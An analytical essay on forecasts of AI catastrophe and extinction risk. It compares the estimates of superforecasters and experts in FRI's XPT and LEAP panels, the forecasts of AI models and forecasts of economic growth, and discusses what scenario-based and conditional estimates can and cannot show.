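High risk estimates may also have lowered people's scores directly. According to Karger and colleagues, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, so they would have scored badly whether or not their concern was justified. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero can underestimate other people's forecasts, but the error would be small in percentage points because the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

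The link also involves unconditional risk, which combines the chance that AGI arrives with the danger if it does. The high scorers may therefore have doubted that AGI would arrive, thought it less dangerous, or both. If they mainly doubted its arrival, recent progress has weakened the case for their low estimates.

### Should errors about speed reduce trust in the 1%?

Low forecasts of AI progress and low forecasts of extinction risk may rest on the same assumption. Sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. This leads to low forecasts of AI progress, and it also supports the expectation that governments will have time to regulate AI and that companies will be slow to give it control. If AI has progressed faster than the sceptics' assumption implied, the assumption is also a weaker reason to expect timely regulation and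 a slow handover of control.

Faster progress could also raise the conditional risk. Suppose a superforecaster estimated it at 1%, assuming that AGI would arrive in 2060 and pose the same small risk every year until 2100. If AGI arrived in 2030 instead, there would be 70 years of risk rather than 40, and the estimate would rise to about 1.75%. If the superforecaster had assumed arrival in 2070, it would rise to about 2.3%. The extra years alone don't bring the estimate close to the experts' 6%, but safety researchers would also have less time to prepare, which might raise it further.

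The other answer is that predicting test scores and predicting how dangerous AGI would be are different skills. Forecasters can predict test scores by extending trends, but the danger depends on what goals AI systems will have, what people will let them do and whether anyone can stop them. In a loose parallel, Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they were good at ordinary questions but significantly worse at conditional ones. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it is a reason not to assume that skill at one kind of forecasting carries over to another. That applies to superforecasters' track records as much as to experts' success at predicting AI test scores.

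Having less trust in the superforecasters' 1% estimate also wouldn't show that the true figure was higher. Experts underestimated AI progress too, and their smaller errors don't establish that they are right about extinction. Giving the two groups' conditional estimates of 1% and 6% equal weight produces an average of 3.5%. Cutting the superforecasters' weight to a quarter would raise that to 4.75%, a much smaller change than replacing their 1% with the experts' 6%.

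The second answer seems closer to the truth, except for arguments that depend on slow progress. A superforecaster who gave 1% because regulators would have decades to prepare should reconsider that forecast. There is less reason to reconsider a 1% forecast based on the extreme difficulty of killing everyone, since test scores provide little evidence about that difficulty. The near-zero correlation in FRI's study gives only weak support for keeping the two kinds of forecast apart, because the accuracy scores combined AI with nuclear weapons, hydrogen and other subjects.

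A better test would compare people within each group on AI questions alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025, could allow this. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a difficult coding test, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. FRI plans to examine what its most accurate panellists believe about other topics. If the superforecasters who were right about AI progress also gave higher conditional risks than their colleagues, we would have more reason to doubt the 1%.

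## Now that both groups expect advanced AI, has the gap in risk closed?

By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on LEAP, FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gave the same median chance that AGI would arrive this century. If the gap between the two groups' AI risk estimates in the XPT came mainly from doubts that advanced AI would arrive, the gap should have nearly disappeared by now. LEAP is well suited to checking this because FRI surveys its members every month over three years and can repeat a question to the same people.

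### Who LEAP's experts are

FRI launched LEAP in June 2025. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. Many of them may never have worked on AI risk, whereas FRI recruited the XPT's AI experts partly through organisations working on existential risk. As a group, LEAP's experts are therefore probably less worried about AI risk than the XPT's were, regardless of anything that has changed since 2022.

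The superforecasters are easier to compare. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others earned it by forecasting very accurately on Good Judgment Open, a public website. LEAP also takes much less work than the XPT, which involved four months of forecasting and debate. In LEAP's first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

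### Both groups expect AGI

In April and May 2026, FRI asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

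In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that a panel will eventually agree that AGI has arrived. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for the experts and by 2047 for the superforecasters.

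If both groups give AGI the same chance of arriving, the arrival component of the gap is zero, and any remaining gap in AI risk by 2100 would have to come from different views of how dangerous AI is, with or without AGI. The superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier, which would, if anything, give them reason to be a little more worried than the experts.

Not all of this agreement is new, though. In the 2022 XPT, the two groups were already fairly close on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, at 75% and 87%. Part of the rise from the XPT survey's 13% and 20% for AGI by 2070 also comes from LEAP's looser definition, under which AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost more than the people it replaces. And because LEAP's question is about how the panel will vote, a forecaster who thinks the panel will be too easily impressed could answer 80% while doubting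 that AGI will really exist.

A question that FRI asked twice shows clearer convergence. The Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated where AI would be on this scale in 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved.

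On one measure of AI progress, superforecasters now expect faster change than experts do. They thought that by 2028 AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts said 2030.

The two groups now largely agree about how much AI will change society, but a large change need not be dangerous, and the superforecasters are more hopeful about the result. About 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts.

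### What the experts think about catastrophe

FRI asked about AI catastrophe in the next wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It used the XPT's threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and specified that AI had to be the direct cause. Forecasters also answered under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, a slow one that leaves AI as a capable assistant and a rapid one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work.

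The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the expert medians for the column without a scenario, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the others.

| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | No scenario assumed | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

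FRI's summary of the wave doesn't give the corresponding medians for superforecasters and refers readers to a fuller report on LEAP's website. Without those medians, we can't tell whether the gap in catastrophe risk has closed, narrowed or grown.

The summary does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance of this by 2050 at 70%, slightly above the median expert's 62%. Both groups thought that if it happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

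The smaller disaster requires only 50 deaths, while a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, over 16 million times as many. Superforecasters' answers about the smaller disaster therefore don't show that they are now at least as worried as experts. They could expect AI to cause accidents and cyberattacks and still think that people would stop the damage long before it became a catastrophe. Good Judgment's superforecasters took a similar view of Carlsmith's premises, expecting humanity to keep power even after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage.

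The experts also expect most AI disasters to fall well short of catastrophe. Their medians are 62% for a harm event by 2050 and 2% for a catastrophe. Since every AI catastrophe would also count as a harm event, these medians imply that only about one in 30 futures with a harm event would include a catastrophe. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about how likely a harm event is to lead to catastrophe, and some expected early disasters to prompt governments to impose safeguards.

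Both groups gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Karger had named regulation as one of the XPT groups' biggest disagreements, so this agreement may mean that their views of the danger are converging too. However, the groups could agree on how likely a restriction is and still disagree about whether it would make much difference.

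### How much could faster progress add to the risk?

The experts' answers for the two scenarios show how much their estimate depends on the pace of AI progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be:

risk = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk at 3.6%. Each ten percentage points added to that chance would raise their risk estimate by only 0.8 points, so at 30% it would be 4.4%.

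FRI also describes a moderate scenario. If the risk in that scenario is between 2% and 10%, moving ten percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress adds at most 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk.

This also limits how much of a gap between the groups could come from disagreement about the pace of progress up to 2030. Suppose the superforecasters agreed with the experts about the risk in each scenario. Even if the superforecasters were certain of slow progress and the experts were certain of rapid progress, the experts' estimate would be only five times the superforecasters'. In the XPT, the experts' median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'.

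The actual differences over the pace of progress are much smaller than that. In a separate FRI survey of AI's economic effects, which ended in February 2026, superforecasters gave rapid progress an average chance of 12.6%. LEAP's experts had given it 23% in the panel's first wave. The two-scenario formula converts those figures into risks of 3.0% and 3.8%, a ratio of less than 1.3.

However, the slow scenario limits progress only up to 2030. AGI could still arrive later, and the experts' 80% for AGI by 2100 suggests that they expect it often would. Their 2% for the slow scenario therefore includes some risk from AGI, and someone who thought AGI would never arrive might give a lower figure. The difference between 2% and 10% shows how much early progress matters to the experts, rather than how much it matters whether AGI arrives at all.

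### Why 5% isn't a fall from 12%

The XPT's AI experts gave a median risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 of 12%, and LEAP's experts gave 5%. These medians come from different groups, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. LEAP's group includes economists and other specialists whom the XPT would not have counted as AI experts. LEAP also required AI to be the direct cause, which may exclude some disasters that XPT participants counted, such as a war that AI helped to start.

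If the XPT's experts had become as confident about AGI as LEAP's panel is, without changing their view of how dangerous it would be, their risk estimate would have gone up. They might also have become more optimistic about safety, but we can't learn that from LEAP's panel, which is made up of other people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that asking the same panel again, as LEAP does, may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. Repeating the catastrophe question would show whether LEAP's experts are becoming more or less worried.

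LEAP's 5% also shouldn't be compared with the XPT's medians for extinction, because it refers to the death of a tenth of humanity rather than nearly everyone. Comparing it with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% would produce a 13-fold gap, most of it due to that difference in definition. Comparing it with the XPT experts' 3% would make experts seem more worried than in 2022, whereas the catastrophe figures suggest they are less worried.

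We can't reliably convert estimates of catastrophe into estimates of extinction. The XPT experts expected about a quarter of catastrophes to end in extinction. Applying that share to LEAP's 5% would give a 1.25% chance of extinction, but the share varied with the group and the deadline.

### Criticism of the scenarios

The 23% that LEAP's experts gave to rapid progress is their forecast of the percentage of panellists who would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best matched the state of AI. FRI first reported these forecasts as the chance of each scenario, although it hadn't asked for that probability directly.

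The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to vote for the rapid scenario is different from the chance she gives that scenario of winning the vote. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of the panel will vote for the rapid scenario and 70% for the moderate one should answer 30%, even though she sees no chance that the rapid scenario will win. Another forecaster might see a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for the rapid scenario, and a 70% chance that nobody does. Her expected share is also 30%, but she thinks rapid progress is a real possibility.

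After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, where comments also credit the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the error. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors still defended treating the answers as the probability that each scenario fits best, because researchers often use a group's later judgement as a stand-in for the truth. That is a reasonable approximation if forecasters understood the question that way, but the answers don't show how many did.

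The correction makes the comparison between 23% and 12.6% less certain. It doesn't affect the limit of 0.8 points, which depends only on the risks in the scenarios, not on how likely anyone thinks the scenarios are.

The same readers complained that even the slow scenario assumed fast progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower option. FRI's author replied that the slow scenario could also be the "best match" for slower futures, and that some people thought AI had already reached it.

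The reply is stronger for software than for robots. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, already close to what LEAP's experts and superforecasters had predicted for the end of the year. But the complaint does reveal a problem for the catastrophe forecasts, because if one expert takes "slow" to mean the scenario exactly as written and another includes a future in which AI stops improving, their risk estimates assume different scenarios.

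### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to collect weekly risk forecasts from AI models through its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At its launch in September, the project took the median of forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

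| AI catastrophe | LEAP experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The models' risk forecasts were higher than those of LEAP's experts at every date. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy, but that doesn't make the models' forecasts a substitute for the missing ones from LEAP's superforecasters. Forecasters who are equally accurate on questions that resolve soon can still give different estimates for 2100. The XPT's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, yet their forecasts of AI catastrophe differed by a factor of almost six.

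The models' forecasts may not be independent evidence either, because the models could be partly repeating published estimates. A model that searches the web for estimates of AI risk could easily find the XPT's results. The 12.3% forecast is very close to the XPT experts' 12%, though that may be a coincidence.

FRI also tested how the models' risk forecasts depend on AI capabilities. Each model first forecast the top score that any AI would reach six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It then forecast the risk assuming faster progress than it had forecast, with a top score that it had given only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. FRI reports that this assumption raised the forecast risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

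This increase is much smaller than the one among LEAP's experts, whose estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. But LEAP's two scenarios describe very different worlds by the end of the decade, whereas the condition here is a somewhat better score in six months, which would be only a mild surprise.

Conditional forecasts have also been AI models' weakest area. FRI researchers told Alexander that when they tested models from about a year earlier, some seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement, but think current models are still worse than top superforecasters on such questions. A new benchmark should measure this better.

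### What a conditional forecast can't show

Even a perfect conditional forecast doesn't show what would happen if someone intervened to make the condition true. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes because a bad economy helps the opposition win, even if its policies do no harm.

The same problem affects the LEAP scenarios. Rapid AI progress may be more likely in futures where governments are racing each other and have rejected regulation, which could themselves raise the risk. So although the experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow, slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. FRI's economists give a similar warning about their own forecasts, which use the same kind of scenarios.

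Researchers could better isolate cause and effect by asking for many conditional forecasts that vary one factor at a time. Making that many forecasts would exhaust people, but AI models could do it at low cost. FRI is testing how good the models' forecasts are with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### The same question about economic growth

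FRI has split disagreement about the economy in a similar way. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey that produced the superforecasters' 12.6%, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast US growth, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They wanted to know whether economists disagree mainly about how quickly AI will advance or about how it will affect the economy. Tom Cunningham had argued in a 2025 essay on growth forecasts that the disagreement was mainly about the speed of AI progress.

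Their method splits the variance (spread) of the forecasts into each economist's own uncertainty and disagreement between economists. It then splits the disagreement into differences over how likely each scenario for AI progress is and differences over the scenarios' effects. For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounted for 16.1% of the total variance and disagreement about AI progress for 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest was individual uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement was therefore about what AI would do to the economy.

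That figure isn't comparable with the XPT's arrival component of 19%. Variance squares differences, which makes a small source of disagreement look even smaller. In percentage points of growth, the typical spread was about 0.6 from different views of AI's effects and 0.08 from different views of AI progress. The ratio between those spreads is roughly seven to one, compared with 54 to one for the variances.

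The economists did expect rapid progress to raise growth, with a median forecast for the years to 2030 of 3.3% a year, compared with 2.0% with slow progress. Their views on progress explain so little of their disagreement about growth partly because most of them gave the rapid scenario similar chances. The middle half of their answers ranged from 7% to 20%, and that difference would change a growth forecast by less than 0.2 percentage points. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely, so the same disagreement about progress would change a catastrophe forecast by a larger proportion.

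Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the same scenario could still disagree about progress. For example, two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may differ on whether it includes capable robots. The researchers doubt that this changes the result much, because the people who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress on mental work and slower progress in robotics.

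The variance calculation compares individual economists, but the survey's medians also allow a comparison between AI experts and superforecasters. The survey included 47 AI experts from AI companies and policy organisations, and 35 superforecasters.

| Annual US growth | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0 |
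| 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 5.3% | 4.0% | 1.3 |

The groups agree about the economy over the next few years, whether or not they assume rapid AI progress. For the late 2040s, the gap between their forecasts more than doubles if they assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Much of their disagreement about the economy is therefore about what happens in the two decades after very capable AI exists.
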